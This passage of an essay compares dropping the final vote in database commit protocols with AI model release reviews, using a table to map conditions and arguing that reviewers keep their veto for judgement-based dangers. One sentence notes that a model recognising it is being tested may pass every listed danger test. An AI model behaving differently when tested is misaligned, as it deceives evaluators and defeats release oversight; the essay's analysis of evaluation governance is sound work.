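2. Each participant checks its rules after every update, so Anna's bank discovers a shortage of money while the work is going on, not at the end.
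3. A transaction that has completed all its operations can no longer fail because it conflicts with another one.
4. The results are already in durable storage.

They also prove which conditions are necessary and sufficient for the last two when each participant is responsible for preserving its own work. Unfinished transactions must never depend on each other in a circle, and none may read another's changes before those changes are final. Every update must be able to survive a crash as soon as the participant acknowledges it, and the database must still be able to undo the updates of aborted transactions.

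Many databases already meet the conditions on conflicts, because they lock data while a transaction is using it. Saving every update immediately is too slow for most databases, but the system can still safely drop the vote, and with it the participants' veto, if the coordinator takes over this duty. In the version that Abdallah and colleagues propose, the coordinator keeps a list of the operations. If a participant crashes and loses its work, the coordinator has it repeat them so that the coordinator's decision can still be carried out.

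Participants can still refuse an operation while the work is under way, so they lose only the right to object at the end. A release process could similarly have each reviewer approve or refuse the results in their area as the tests finish, and let the developer release the model after the last approval without another vote. The table shows what would have to be in place first.

| Condition in a database | Counterpart before a release | Can the developer secure it? |
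|---|---|---|
| Every operation acknowledged | Every agreed test finished, with a reviewer's signature on the result | Yes |
| Rules checked after each update | Each result compared with its threshold as it comes in | Mostly, with a margin for chance |
| No late conflicts | No change to the model, its safeguards or its intended users after the tests | Yes, but attackers may still find new methods |
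| Results in durable storage | Safeguards and monitoring already running | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |
| **No other legitimate reason to vote no** | **No danger outside the agreed tests** | **No** |

The last row is the obstacle. Abdallah and colleagues can meet every condition because a database participant has a short, known list of reasons to vote no. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could be dangerous, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may pass the tests for every danger on the list. A reviewer might also learn something the day before release that none of the earlier approvals covered.

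A developer could still drop the final vote on matters such as server security if the responsible team has already confirmed them and an automatic check would catch any later change. For dangers that require judgement, reviewers should keep their veto until the release. A developer that wants them to give it up sooner should take on a duty like the coordinator's and show that it can quickly restrict or withdraw the model if the decision turns out to be wrong. It can't meet that condition if it plans to publish the weights.
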